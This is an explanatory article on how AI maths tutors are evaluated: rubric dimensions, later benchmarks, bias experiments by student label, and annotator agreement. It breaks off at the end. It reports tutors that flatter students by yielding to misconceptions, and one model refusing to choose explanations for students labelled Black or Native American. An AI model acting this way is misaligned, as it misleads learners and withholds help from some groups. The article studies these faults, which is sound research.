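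GPT-4 located the mistake in 84% of its replies, as often as any tutor in the table, but revealed the answer in about 47%. Llama-3.1-405B located the mistake as often and revealed the answer much less, so a tutor can locate a mistake without revealing the answer.

The prompt may partly explain why GPT-4 revealed so many answers. Each model was instructed to act as an experienced maths teacher and respond "in a useful and caring way", in at most one sentence. The prompt didn't include an instruction to withhold the answer, so GPT-4's score reflects its default behaviour and might have been different with one.

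The type of problem also made a difference. GPT-4 withheld the answer in about two thirds of its replies to MathDial conversations but in only about a quarter of its replies to Bridge conversations. Many Bridge problems have a single step, which leaves little to hint at before the answer itself, yet Sonnet still withheld the answer in about 91% of its Bridge replies. The figures for each dataset are approximate because the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of replies.

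The name "human-likeness" is misleading. Annotators gave the desired label to only 35% of replies from the novice tutors, who were human, compared with 94% of replies from a small Llama model. The annotators were probably rewarding complete, polished sentences, which language models produce easily.

Most models were neutral in tone, and no human or AI tutor wrote anything the annotators considered offensive. Neutral replies and replies rated "to some extent" both count as misses in the table, so the percentages don't distinguish a tutor that nearly located the mistake from one that ignored it.

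### Newer models on the same dimensions

Researchers have since scored newer models on four of the eight dimensions. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used conversations from an extended version of MRBench and scored the replies with FATE, their own small model. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) tested GPT-5 on a different set of maths problems. They scored only its factually correct replies, once with GPT-5 itself and once with LoMTL, a small model that Naeem and colleagues trained on MRBench's human labels.

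| Model | Scored by | Mistake identified | Mistake located | Guidance | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FATE | 100 | 78 | 90 | 63.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | FATE | 98 | 75.5 | 90 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | FATE | 98.5 | 77.5 | 90.5 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | FATE | 91.5 | 72.5 | 85.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 94 | 81 | 90 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | LoMTL | 85 | 66 | 64 | 20 |

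These numbers are not directly comparable with the human ratings from 2024. GPT-4's 84% for locating mistakes is higher than the scores of all four models that FATE rated, but that doesn't show tutors have become worse. The two GPT-5 rows cover the same replies, so the difference in actionability, 76% versus 20%, comes only from the choice of scorer.

The scorers agree that these models are better at recognising a mistake than at showing the student exactly where it is. FATE also found actionability the weakest dimension for all four of its models. In Al Hannan and colleagues' example of an actionability failure, the tutor correctly explains the student's misunderstanding about digits but then states the next answer, leaving the student nothing to do.

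Neither study reports how often the models revealed the answer, the dimension on which GPT-4 did so badly, but there is some evidence that the fault persisted. Petukhova and colleagues found that many of GPT-5's replies contained the full solution. In 54.3% of comparisons, their annotators preferred a much smaller model trained for tutoring to GPT-5. Their most common reasons for rejecting GPT-5 were that it revealed the final answer and gave the student less help with reasoning.

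An explicit instruction can produce the opposite pattern. Jacobs and colleagues told a voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to help children with Scratch tasks without revealing the solution, and had 23 children aged 9 to 13 use it in class. People labelled the tutor's 1,170 turns about the tasks and found no complete solution in any single turn, although the tutor could still have given one away over several turns.

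The same tutor missed the error in 61.5% of the 603 turns with an error to discuss, compared with 15.7% of 51 such turns in a pilot without children. The researcher in the pilot began each conversation by describing the error. The children typically said about six words at a time and often just answered "yes", and the tutor had to find their errors on the shared screen. The two phases also used different preview versions of the model.

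The 61.5% is a share of turns, so one uncorrected error can count several times. The tutor might also have been dealing with something else in the program. Even so, the study shows that a perfect score for withholding the answer is little evidence that the rest of the teaching is good. It also shows that a tutor can score well on actionability while giving wrong instructions, since the next action was clear in 95.8% of turns but nearly a fifth of all turns contained a wrong instruction.

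### What "does not reveal the answer" leaves out

MRBench's counterpart to equitable tutoring requires only that the tutor not reveal the final answer, so "Good try!" passes even though it gives the student nothing to work on. The novice tutors often wrote replies like this. Their replies averaged 45 characters, and Maurya and colleagues cite "this is a good try" as typical. The novices withheld the answer in 48 of their 60 replies, but only 7 replies offered proper guidance and one was actionable. Withholding the answer is not a fair measure of equitable tutoring, because it would rate these novices far above GPT-4 and about level with Llama-3.1-405B.

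The full set of eight scores reveals empty praise, because it scores poorly on guidance and actionability. But the eight dimensions can still miss a tutor that does the student's thinking. Suppose a student chooses the wrong operation and the tutor replies, "Not quite. Multiply 3 by 12, then subtract 7." The tutor has identified the mistake, given correct guidance and made the next step clear without revealing the final answer. But it has also chosen the operations for the student, who now only has to do the arithmetic.

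Later schemes narrow this gap. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) treats revealing key solution steps as a failure, as well as revealing the answer, so the instruction to multiply would fail. *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis, 2025) is a pilot study of Socratic tutoring, which means teaching through questions. It uses a single criterion that requires the tutor to help the student without directly giving the answer, so "Good try!" fails because it contains no help.

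Jacobs and colleagues added a dimension for whether the tutor prompts the student to think and contribute. An open question counts as "yes" and a simple yes-or-no check as "to some extent". In their classroom study, 54.9% of turns contained an open question and 27.6% invited no answer. This dimension is closer to the 2023 idea of room to think than checking whether the tutor withheld the solution.

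*REAT* (2026), which describes a system for training maths tutors, uses a scale from 0 to 4 for scaffolding. Giving the answer directly scores 0. Asking a question and immediately answering it scores 2, for "pseudo-scaffolding". A score of 4 requires guidance that helps the student make the key inference independently.

### Linked dimensions and overall grades

Maurya and colleagues told their annotators to treat the eight dimensions as independent, so that a bad impression on one would not affect the others. They acknowledge that the dimensions are linked, since a reply that reveals the answer is less likely to leave the student with a next step. But the links do not always hold, and in their example, "24 x 10 = ?" gives the student something to do without any guidance.

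Separate labels are useful to a developer because a single grade would have hidden that GPT-4 needed to reveal less and the novices needed to say more. But a school choosing one tutor, or a developer training a model to give better replies, still needs a way to combine the labels.

The simplest way to combine the ratings is to add them up. Petukhova and Kochmar note that earlier work did this with equal weights, which produced many ties. In one of their examples, an expert's reply was encouraging but only partly actionable, while Sonnet's was neutral in tone and fully actionable. The two replies received the same total, though Sonnet's gave the student more to do.

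They therefore gave each dimension *d* a weight *w* and multiplied it by the reply's score *s* on that dimension:

total = Σ *w*(*d*) × *s*(*d*).

Mistake location, guidance and coherence each have a weight of 1. Mistake identification and actionability each have 0.5, withholding the answer and human-likeness each have 0.25, and tone has 0.05, so the maximum total is 4.55. For most dimensions, the score *s* is 1, 0.5 or 0. For withholding the answer, a tutor gets 0.5 if it reveals a correct answer and 0 if it reveals an incorrect one.

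For the pencil replies, the two methods give these totals:

| Reply | Equal weights (out of 8) | Petukhova and Kochmar's weights (out of 4.55) |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct, well done" | 4 | 1.55 |
| "Good try!" | 4 | 1.55 |
| "The answer is 29" | 3.5 | 1.65 |
| "Not quite. How many pencils are in one box, and how many boxes are there?" | 7 | 4.025 |

The question about boxes clearly scores highest under both methods. With equal weights, the false "Correct, well done" scores higher than the true "The answer is 29", mainly because of its friendly tone. The new weights put "The answer is 29" ahead by a tenth of a point. If the annotator changes the doubtful coherence label to "no", the total for "Correct, well done" drops from 1.55 to 0.55, so a single judgment about the meaning of "coherent" matters more here than the choice of weights.

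Petukhova and Kochmar treated their weights as a starting hypothesis and checked them against people's choices between pairs of replies. Where the totals differed by more than half a point, the annotators agreed with the ranking in 88% of cases, though this figure comes from only 22 shared pairs. After discussing their choices, the annotators arrived at an order of priorities:

1. factual accuracy, without contradiction or nonsense;
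2. identifying and locating the mistake;
3. scaffolding and a clear next step;
4. addressing the student's main misunderstanding;
5. not revealing the final answer;
6. clarity and coherence.

Factual accuracy comes first, though it is not one of MRBench's dimensions, and coherence comes last despite having had one of the highest weights. Petukhova and Kochmar, in their later study with Nguyen, checked factual accuracy before anything else. When they compared overall scores, they gave every inaccurate reply zero, a rule that would separate "Correct, well done" from "Good try!".

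No fixed weights will suit every point in a conversation. The annotators generally preferred hints but accepted that a tutor should give the solution if hints have failed, so Petukhova and Kochmar gave a low weight to withholding the answer.

Rubrics can conflict over whether a tutor should point out a mistake or let the student find it. A tutor who asks "How did you get 15?" may have seen the error and decided not to mention it. MRBench's annotators could mark this reply down for both identification and location. In contrast, *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) describes a rubric that gives 0 to a tutor who points out a maths error directly and 1 to a tutor who asks the student to explain their thinking or think again.

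This may partly explain why the expert humans in MRBench identified mistakes in only 76% of their replies, a lower rate than five of the seven models. Some experts may have missed the error, and others may have chosen a question that didn't reveal it. Petukhova and Kochmar saw the same conflict. Their annotators sometimes preferred replies that scaffolded well but had lost points for not naming the mistake. More precise labels can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to teach.

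Zhao and colleagues reduced the overlap by changing the list. They merged identification and location because a tutor must do both to respond to a specific mistake. They dropped coherence because their scaffolding label already covered it, and human-likeness because automatic judges rated it unreliably. They kept scaffolding and actionability separate after finding that a tutor could break a problem into smaller questions and then answer them itself. The five remaining labels are all yes or no, which removes the unclear middle answer but gives no credit for a partly successful reply.

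### Beyond mistakes in maths

Every conversation in MRBench ends with a mistake or confusion, so the desired answer for mistake identification is always "yes". A tutor that began every reply with "Not quite" could score very well on that dimension, but it would wrongly correct students who were right. The small model in the 2023 study similarly tended to answer "Almost", even to a correct Italian phrase.

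Schemes for ordinary lessons need labels for students who are right. Pauzi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both allow "not applicable" when there is no mistake. Jacobs and colleagues also label turns in which the tutor diagnoses a nonexistent error, which made up 4.1% of the Scratch tutor's turns. In the only session without a missed error, the tutor reported 11 errors that weren't there.

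Tutors also do more than correct mistakes. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a maths benchmark built around six teaching principles: challenge, explanation, modelling, practice, questioning and feedback. Each principle has three criteria, and four general criteria apply to every reply, for a total of 22. Feedback accounts for only 35.8% of the principles tested, so a scheme limited to responses to mistakes would miss much of the teaching.

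For each criterion, the new reply wins, ties or loses against a reference reply. Unlike MRBench's scale, this one depends on how good the reference reply is. Language models wrote the reference replies in this benchmark, so a reply can win by being better than another model's without teaching well.

Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *EduEVAL-DB*, extend evaluation to science, language and social science. Their rubric covers five "pedagogical risks", each of which is either present or absent:

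- factual error;
- lack of depth, when the tutor states a conclusion without the reasoning behind it;
- lack of focus, when irrelevant details take up the student's attention;
- unsuitable level, such as university language for a nine-year-old;
- ideological bias, including stereotypes and one-sided values.

Unlike MRBench, this rubric has separate criteria for an explanation's truth, its suitability for the student's age and the values it conveys. A correct and friendly explanation can therefore fail because the student wouldn't understand it. But the rubric is for single explanations, not dialogue. It has no label for whether the tutor noticed a mistake or gave the student a chance to answer, so a tutor that explains everything well but never asks a question could pass all five criteria.

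The way the researchers made the dataset also limits what it can show about real tutors. They instructed GPT-5 to play teachers with particular weaknesses, such as one who is confidently inaccurate or one who rambles. Each explanation's labels come from the role GPT-5 was playing, and expert teachers checked about 30% of them. The dataset has 139 questions and exactly 139 explanations with each of the first four risks, which suggests that each flawed teacher was assigned one fault, whereas a real explanation can be wrong, rambling and too advanced at once. The sarcastic teacher, who supplies the examples of bias, covers only 20 questions.

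Other schemes divide a single fault into its possible causes. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) concerns tutors that give in when a student insists on a misconception. A tutor can endorse the misconception directly, defer to what the student's teacher supposedly said, soften the correction because the student is upset, cite an unusual case in which the student would be right, or stay too vague to correct anything. MRBench would record most of these as a failure to identify the mistake, but a developer would need to fix each one differently.

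*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list, with 29 kinds of failure in four groups: factual, workflow, diagnostic and pedagogical. A language model used the list to label 900 conversations between users and 35 chatbots that college educators had set up for their own purposes. The researchers also had each educator's instructions, so they could check whether the chatbot did what the educator intended.

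The most common failure, which MRBench has no label for, was skipping a step that the educator had required. This happened in 53.8% of the conversations. In 37.1%, the chatbot overloaded the user with information or with several questions at once, and 10.1% contained incorrect content. Liu and colleagues also count an unsuitable teaching strategy as a failure, such as responding with Socratic questions when a student only needs to look up a definition.

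## Equitable tutoring: room to think and equal treatment

To rate "equitable tutoring", an annotator reads one reply to one student and judges whether it leaves that student room to think. The rating involves no comparison between students, although the phrase suggests that a tutor treats different students equally well. *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* explains the choice of word in a short appendix, arguing that room to think makes education fairer.

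### The argument for the word

The argument starts from "interpretive authority", the power to decide what an idea means and which answers count. In conventional tutoring, the expert holds this power, so the student hears mainly the expert's view, which the expert sometimes imposes. If teachers act as fellow learners, students can propose ideas and build knowledge with them. The researchers expect such students to feel welcome and to leave school with a positive view of themselves and the subject. They regard this as a goal of education, so they conclude that more chances to contribute mean more equity.

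Macina and colleagues linked the criterion to classroom research in their MathDial paper, where they credit "equitable tutoring" to the biologist Kimberly Tanner. Her 2013 essay *Structure Matters* describes 21 strategies for getting more students to take part in a lesson. A teacher can wait several seconds after asking a question, give everyone time to write before anyone speaks, let students talk in pairs, or hear several answers before commenting on any. A teacher who calls on the first student to raise a hand hears mostly from students who are already quick and confident.

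Much of Tanner's classroom approach concerns how a teacher divides attention among many students, but a private tutor has only one. A tutoring program can't correct an imbalance between students within a single conversation, so only the balance between tutor and student carries over. The program can still ask before it explains, and ask for a student's reasons before it judges the answer.

The evidence in the appendix also supports active learning better than it supports equity. The researchers cite a 2014 review that found students performed better in science, engineering and maths when they took an active part in class. But average performance can rise whether the gap between groups narrows, stays the same or widens.

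### What a reply invites the student to do

The 2023 paper also draws on two theories of how students learn. One is the ICAP framework, which Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie set out in 2014. It sorts what students do into four modes, from passive to interactive, and predicts that they learn more with each step. The table applies the modes to the pencil problem, in which the student added 3 boxes to 12 pencils and got 15.

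| Mode | What the student does | A tutor reply that invites it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Takes in information without doing anything visible with it | "Each box holds 12 pencils, so multiply 3 by 12 and take away 7." |
| Active | Works with the material without adding to it | "Copy out the part that tells you how many pencils are in a box." |
| Constructive | Produces something that goes beyond the material | "What does your 15 count?" |
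| Interactive | Builds on a partner's ideas while the partner builds on theirs | "You say 15 pencils. I drew three boxes with 12 in each. How could we check who is right?" |

ICAP classifies the student's behaviour, but an annotator who rates a single tutor reply sees only what the tutor invites the student to do. The student may answer "What does your 15 count?" with "dunno". The interactive mode is even harder to judge from one reply, because both sides have to contribute ideas over several turns. Visible behaviour is also an imperfect sign of thought, since a student who silently reads an explanation may be working through every step.

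The other theory, from Brian Reiser's *Scaffolding Complex Learning* (2004), distinguishes two ways to support a student. Structuring makes the task more manageable, for example by breaking it into steps or narrowing the choices. Problematizing makes the student face a difficulty they would otherwise pass over, which can make the work harder for a while. A tutor who asks "How many pencils are in one box, and how many boxes are there?" is structuring the pencil problem. A tutor who asks "What does your 15 count?" is problematizing it, because the student has to notice that 15 counts neither boxes nor pencils.

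Macina and colleagues based MathDial's "focus" moves on structuring and its "probing" moves on problematizing. One probing question is "Are you sure you need to add here?"

A tutor needs to both structure and problematize. A tutor that only structures can lead a student to 29 through a series of small sums without the student ever choosing an operation, while one that only problematizes may ask a student who is already lost to explain something they can't.

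### From wording to a rating

The descriptions of equitable tutoring use different criteria. The rating statement in the 2023 paper ends with "engaging student in other ways", a phrase so broad that an annotator could give a tutor credit for telling a joke. The appendix adds that students should feel welcome in the discussion. The rating statement omits this, and an annotator would find it hard to judge from one reply.

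The MathDial version by Macina and colleagues emphasises exploring solutions, which suits a student who is stuck on a maths problem but fits less well once the student has solved it. If the tutor then sets a harder problem, that clearly satisfies the 2023 wording, which mentions follow-up challenges. But an annotator using the MathDial wording could reasonably decide that there was no solution left to explore.

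Zhao and colleagues' rubrics for scaffolding and actionability cover much of this criterion without naming it, and they are easier to apply. To count as scaffolding, a reply must ask a specific question or set a specific task that brings the student closer to the solution, and the tutor must not answer its own question in the same turn. "What happens when the coronary arteries get blocked?" passes, but "Have you heard of the coronary arteries?" fails because the student can answer it without getting closer to the solution. To be actionable, a reply must leave the student with real thinking to do, which rules out "Does that make sense?"

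These rubrics are stricter than the 2023 statement about empty questions, but they don't separate calculating from explaining. "What is 50/60?" can pass both. An annotator who wants to measure room to think should therefore record three things separately:

- A question or task the student can answer. It should need more than a yes or no, and the tutor should leave it open. The annotator has to read the earlier turns to judge whether it is within this student's reach.
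- An invitation to explain, such as "Why did you add?" A tutor who asks "Do you understand?" invites only a yes.
- A follow-up challenge, which matters most when the student is right. "Yes, 29. What if each box held 10?" gives the student something new to do, and "That is correct" doesn't.

Under the 2023 wording, any one of these earns credit. Recording them separately would show whether a tutor only ever asks for the next number.

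### Testing for unequal treatment

An annotator could apply these checks perfectly and still miss that the tutor asks some students for explanations and gives others the answer. Assessing group fairness, which means giving students of different backgrounds tutoring of equal quality, requires comparing how the tutor treats different students. The usual experiment keeps the student's work the same, changes only the information the model receives about the student, and compares the results.

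Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment on whole tutoring conversations. Five tutors worked through maths, physics and chemistry questions with a simulated student who was struggling, unmotivated and inclined to ask for the answer. The tutor's instructions contained one sentence about the student, such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." Other versions changed the student's immigration background, first language or family income. The simulated student's instructions stayed the same, so a "student whose first language is a language other than English" still wrote fluent English. The experiment therefore tests how a tutor reacts to the label, not how it handles a learner's actual English.

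A language model scored each conversation. For each question, the researchers subtracted one group's score from the other's and ranked the differences by size. With *W*⁺ as the sum of the ranks where group A did better and *W*⁻ as the sum where group B did, the effect size is

*r* = (*W*⁺ − *W*⁻) / (*W*⁺ + *W*⁻).

It is 1 or −1 if every difference favours the same group and 0 if the differences balance out. The researchers treat values of 0.10 or more in either direction as meaningful.

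The gaps were largest in physics. Averaged over the five measures of teaching, the gap by first language was 0.281 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.206 for GPT-5-mini. Gaps by gender and income were generally smaller. In maths, the label mainly affected how much the tutors scaffolded and whether they left the student a next step. In physics and chemistry, it had more effect on how gently they corrected mistakes.

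Training a model to tutor did not remove the gaps. TutorRL-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with rewards for good teaching. In physics, its gap in tone was smaller than the original model's (0.163 versus 0.294), but its gap in recognising mistakes was larger (0.212 versus 0.150). Its gap by first language was larger than the original's in all three subjects.

These figures are averages of absolute values, so they don't show which group the tutor favoured, and chance alone keeps them above zero. If the tutor has no real preference and 100 questions give different scores for two groups, the size of *r* is still typically 0.08 to 0.09. With 50 such questions, it exceeds 0.10. Averages close to the threshold may be noise, though chance is less likely to explain the largest ones. The researchers' other test is a better guide because it counts a violation only when the 95% confidence interval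 excludes zero.

#### Feedback on the same essay

Experiments on written feedback show more clearly which students receive which kinds of feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 essays by eighth-grade students. The models received the same essays each time, with a different sentence about the writer.

When a student was labelled an "English language learner", the models wrote more about spelling, vocabulary and verb tense, and less about evidence, argument and reasoning. For identical essays, students labelled as high achievers received suggestions such as "Consider expanding on this thought to address potential counterarguments", while a typical comment for those labelled as low achievers was to correct a misspelled word. In ICAP terms, the models invited high achievers to construct something and low achievers to copy a correction.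 Students labelled as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts.

To measure the shift, Tan and colleagues took the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each label and calculated what share of all feedback words they made up, leaving out common words and words from the essay topics.

| Label | Share with no label | Increase with the label |
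|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 3.8 points |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 points |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 points |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 points |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 points |

The researchers chose the words because they were more common in the labelled feedback, so some increase was almost certain. The table helps compare the sizes of the shifts, but it isn't independent evidence that they exist. The prompt also called for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which is a reason for a model to adapt to a learning disability or to a student still learning English, but it is much harder to see what need the label "Black" could indicate.

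#### The level of an explanation

Two other studies measured the difficulty of the explanations that models gave different students. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested 27 student labels by having models either choose among ready-made explanations or write new ones. They found the most bias for income and disability and the least for sex and race. But their formula divides each score by the spread within its own category, so a category with tiny gaps can score as high as one with large gaps. The ranking therefore shows little about how much the explanations differed in difficulty.

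The direction of the bias also depended on the task. GPT-4o chose harder texts for disabled students than for others, but wrote easier ones for them. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose a text in more than 90% of cases when the student was labelled "black" or "native american", and in less than 20% for every other label. The researchers left these refusals out of their bias scores, although a student who gets no explanation is worse off than one who gets an easy one.

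*Language, Caste, and Context* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to India, varying caste and language of schooling as well as income. On problems from the country's engineering entrance exam, students from English-language schools received explanations 1.7 to 1.9 school grades more complex than students from Hindi or regional-language schools did. A gap remained even between students at India's most prestigious engineering institutes.

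The researchers also report the effect of income as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.53 in one analysis and from 0.52 to 0.79 in another, a small to fairly large effect. Each profile combined six or seven traits and the researchers sampled only 100 profiles per country, so the effect of one trait is harder to isolate than when only a single label changes.

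Both studies measured the complexity of the models' own explanations with readability formulas, which rely on features such as word and sentence length. But an explanation with shorter sentences may be better. The results therefore show that the models treated students differently, but showing that they treated some students worse would require judging the teaching itself.

#### Names, dialect and null results

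Few students tell a tutor their race or income, so experiments with weaker signals are closer to real use. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names associated with a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for one tutor, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which showed the fewest gaps with explicit labels but reached 0.205 when names signalled both gender and ethnicity. Their study used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), one for each combination, so it can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of a particular name.

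Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues found no clear effect of dialect on automated scoring in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*. They collected 394 answers that contained a feature of African American English, such as "they be similar", and made a copy of each with only that feature changed to standard English. GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4. The originals scored 0.02 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher.

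This interval excludes a penalty of 0.2 points, which the researchers considered enough to lower a student's grade by half a letter on some assignments. But most of the standard versions still contained other nonstandard grammar or spelling, so the test could miss a penalty for the dialect as a whole. A second prompt told the model to ignore dialect, and scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the copies. That prompt also no longer required a complete explanation for full marks, which could account for much of the rise.

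*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes an experiment by Melissa Warr in which an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, scored identical writing differently depending on the student's race, income and type of school. The order of the prompts within a conversation also affected the scores, so an evaluator should start a new conversation for each student description.

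The results for feedback and scoring may not apply to dialogue, where a student can object or ask again. The newest tutor in these experiments is GPT-5-mini, so they also don't show how large the gaps are in the leading models of late 2026.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A tutor that replies "The answer is 29" to everybody treats all groups equally but gives no student room to think. The opposite failure, giving every student some room to think but treating groups unequally, is harder to see. Suppose a tutor asks native speakers "Why did you add 3 and 12?" and English learners "How many pencils are in one box?" Both replies could earn credit for a learning opportunity because each contains a question the student can answer, but only the native speakers get to explain their reasoning.

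An evaluation can report both qualities by giving results separately for each group. The figures below are invented and show the share of replies that offer a learning opportunity.

| Tutor | Native speakers | English learners | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| B | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 25 points |
| C | 75% | 74% | 74.5% | 1 point |

A school that compared only the averages would see almost no difference between B and C. If it looked only at the gaps, it would choose A, which gives English learners far less room to think than B does. Zhao and colleagues' results show a milder version of this problem. With explicit labels, the most even-handed of their five tutors was LLaMA-3.1-8B, which the researchers describe as the weakest.

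Such a report needs many more replies than an overall rating does. If about half of the replies in each group offer a learning opportunity, 100 independent replies per group give a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the gap between groups. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 750 replies per group, though fewer may be enough if both groups work on the same questions. The evaluator should also state which group received better replies, since an average of absolute gaps doesn't show this.

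Knowing a student's background may change how raters judge the tutor's replies, so Zhao and colleagues hid it from their annotators and told the automatic judge to ignore it. But an annotator who doesn't know that a student is learning English can't tell whether simpler wording was a sensible adaptation or a sign of low expectations.

Tutor replies can differ between students and still be equal in quality, and ICAP offers a way to judge this by the thinking each reply asks for. A tutor can use short sentences and common words with an English learner and still ask for an explanation, such as "What does your 15 count?" If the tutor drops the question and corrects the student's spelling instead, it has simplified the thinking as well as the language. An evaluator could therefore let the reading level vary between groups but check that the share of replies asking for an explanation stays the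 same.

### Whether to keep the word

One argument for the broad word "equitable" is that equity in education includes who gets to speak and whose ideas count, a connection that "learning opportunity" loses. The essay experiment also suggests that the two meanings belong together, because part of the unequal treatment was that some students were invited to think more than others. An evaluator who uses the word may be more likely to ask which students receive the good questions. The 2023 paper warns that tutors could fail some groups of learners and give further advantages to those who use them.

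The case for a narrower name is that people read scores without reading appendices. A school that sees a high rating for "equitable tutoring" will probably conclude that somebody has checked how the tutor treats different groups, even though the annotators judged only single replies. Researchers in the field also use "equitable" to mean group fairness. Zhao and colleagues, for example, write that existing benchmarks don't examine whether good tutoring is "distributed equitably across student groups".

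In a table of results, the narrower name "learning opportunity" is safer because it describes what the annotator judged and leaves "group fairness" for comparisons between students. Researchers can still explain in the text why they believe giving students room to think serves equity.

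## Who the annotators are and how far they agree

A score on any criterion, such as learning opportunity, starts as one person's judgment of a few lines of text. Its value depends on who that person is, what they could see, and whether someone else would have agreed.

### Who judges

The four people who labelled MRBench all had postgraduate degrees in computer science. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience, because they thought annotators only needed to understand middle-school maths and judge replies as a possible user, such as a student, would. This is reasonable for some of the eight dimensions, since anyone who can do the sum can see whether a reply reveals the answer. It is harder to defend for guidance, because a hint that is clear to somebody with a postgraduate degree may be useless to an eleven-year-old, and teachers have more experience of watching children that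 age work through problems.

Many of the "educators" in this research are people who reported teaching experience on a recruitment website. Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hired 35 annotators for *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and filtered for teaching experience. They acknowledge that Prolific does not verify such claims, so some of the 35 may never have taught.

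Teachers may also feel unqualified for part of the work. In *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026), educators assessed the tasks in a planned benchmark and gave only 1,128 of 2,632 possible ratings. They skipped 69% of the ratings for tasks about evaluating a student's performance. If the less qualified educators did the skipping, as the researchers suspect, the remaining ratings are better informed but come from fewer people. The educators agreed more strongly that the tasks were realistic (4.24 out of 5) than that the criteria were sufficient to judge good teaching (3.93).

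Students seldom act as judges, and their opinions may bear little relation to teachers' opinions. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) compared teachers' ratings of automatic feedback on English learners' essays with the reactions of the students who received it. Teachers gave an average rating of 4.12 to feedback that students liked and 3.83 to feedback that students disliked, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The study covers written comments, so students might agree more with teachers about a conversation.

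### What the annotators see and know

An annotator who sees too little of the lesson can mistake a sensible reply for a poor one. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues showed their annotators a maths problem and the first five turns of two conversations, but not the wrong solution the student had started from. The LLM tutor sometimes continued from the last correct step of that solution and sometimes started afresh. Annotators found it much more engaging than the human tutor when it continued from the student's work, and less engaging when it started afresh. The researchers suspect that starting afresh looked like inattention to annotators who couldn't see that the student's solution contained nothing worth keeping.

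The same annotators did not know that one of the tutors was an AI. This is sensible because a rater who expects machines to be cold, or always right, may find what they expect. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), which examines whether computer science students experience a tutor differently when they believe it is human, describes earlier comparisons of human and AI feedback as having mixed results. Blinding is also never complete, because raters can guess from a tutor's style that, for example, one who types "ok good!" without a capital letter is probably a person.

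Training varies just as much. Maurya and colleagues gave their four annotators a training document and spoken instructions, then had them practise on eight dialogues and review the guidelines. The researchers avoided recruitment sites to keep control of the training. Survey participants on Prolific, one such site, typically get a page of definitions and perhaps one example.

Researchers have to decide whether annotators rate one reply at a time or choose the better of two. Ratings show whether a reply meets a standard, but annotators draw the line between "yes" and "to some extent" in different places. Choosing between two replies avoids that problem but doesn't show whether either is good. The two methods also need different statistics.

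### How kappa works

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is the share of replies to which they give the same label. But two people who say "yes" to nearly everything will often agree without paying attention. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 50 replies gives useful guidance:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 35 | 5 |
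| **Rater A: no** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 40 replies, or 80%. Each rater says "yes" to 40 of the 50. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "yes" to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the replies and both "no" to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone would produce 68% agreement. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

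The raters covered only three eighths of the distance between chance and full agreement.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If each rater had said "yes" to 25 replies and they still agreed on 40, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.6. If each had said "yes" to 45 and they agreed on 40, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be slightly negative, at −0.11. The raters agree equally often in all these cases. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (2026) reports it among teachers who rated automatically generated questions. For two of the criteria, the teachers' kappa was low although they mostly gave the same labels. The paper therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when one label is much more common than the other. AC1 is 0.71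 for the 50 replies in the table.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a good kappa. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) contrasts two common guides. Landis and Koch call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, while McHugh reserves "strong" for 0.80 to 0.90. A kappa from a small sample is also imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.03 to 0.72 for the example above, so a sample of 50 replies is barely enough to tell poor agreement from good.

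Cohen's kappa, the version calculated here, measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can be used when some ratings are missing.

### Agreement in practice

The table below also includes *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for harmful teaching. Crowdworkers carried out the last of three stages of checks on its examples.

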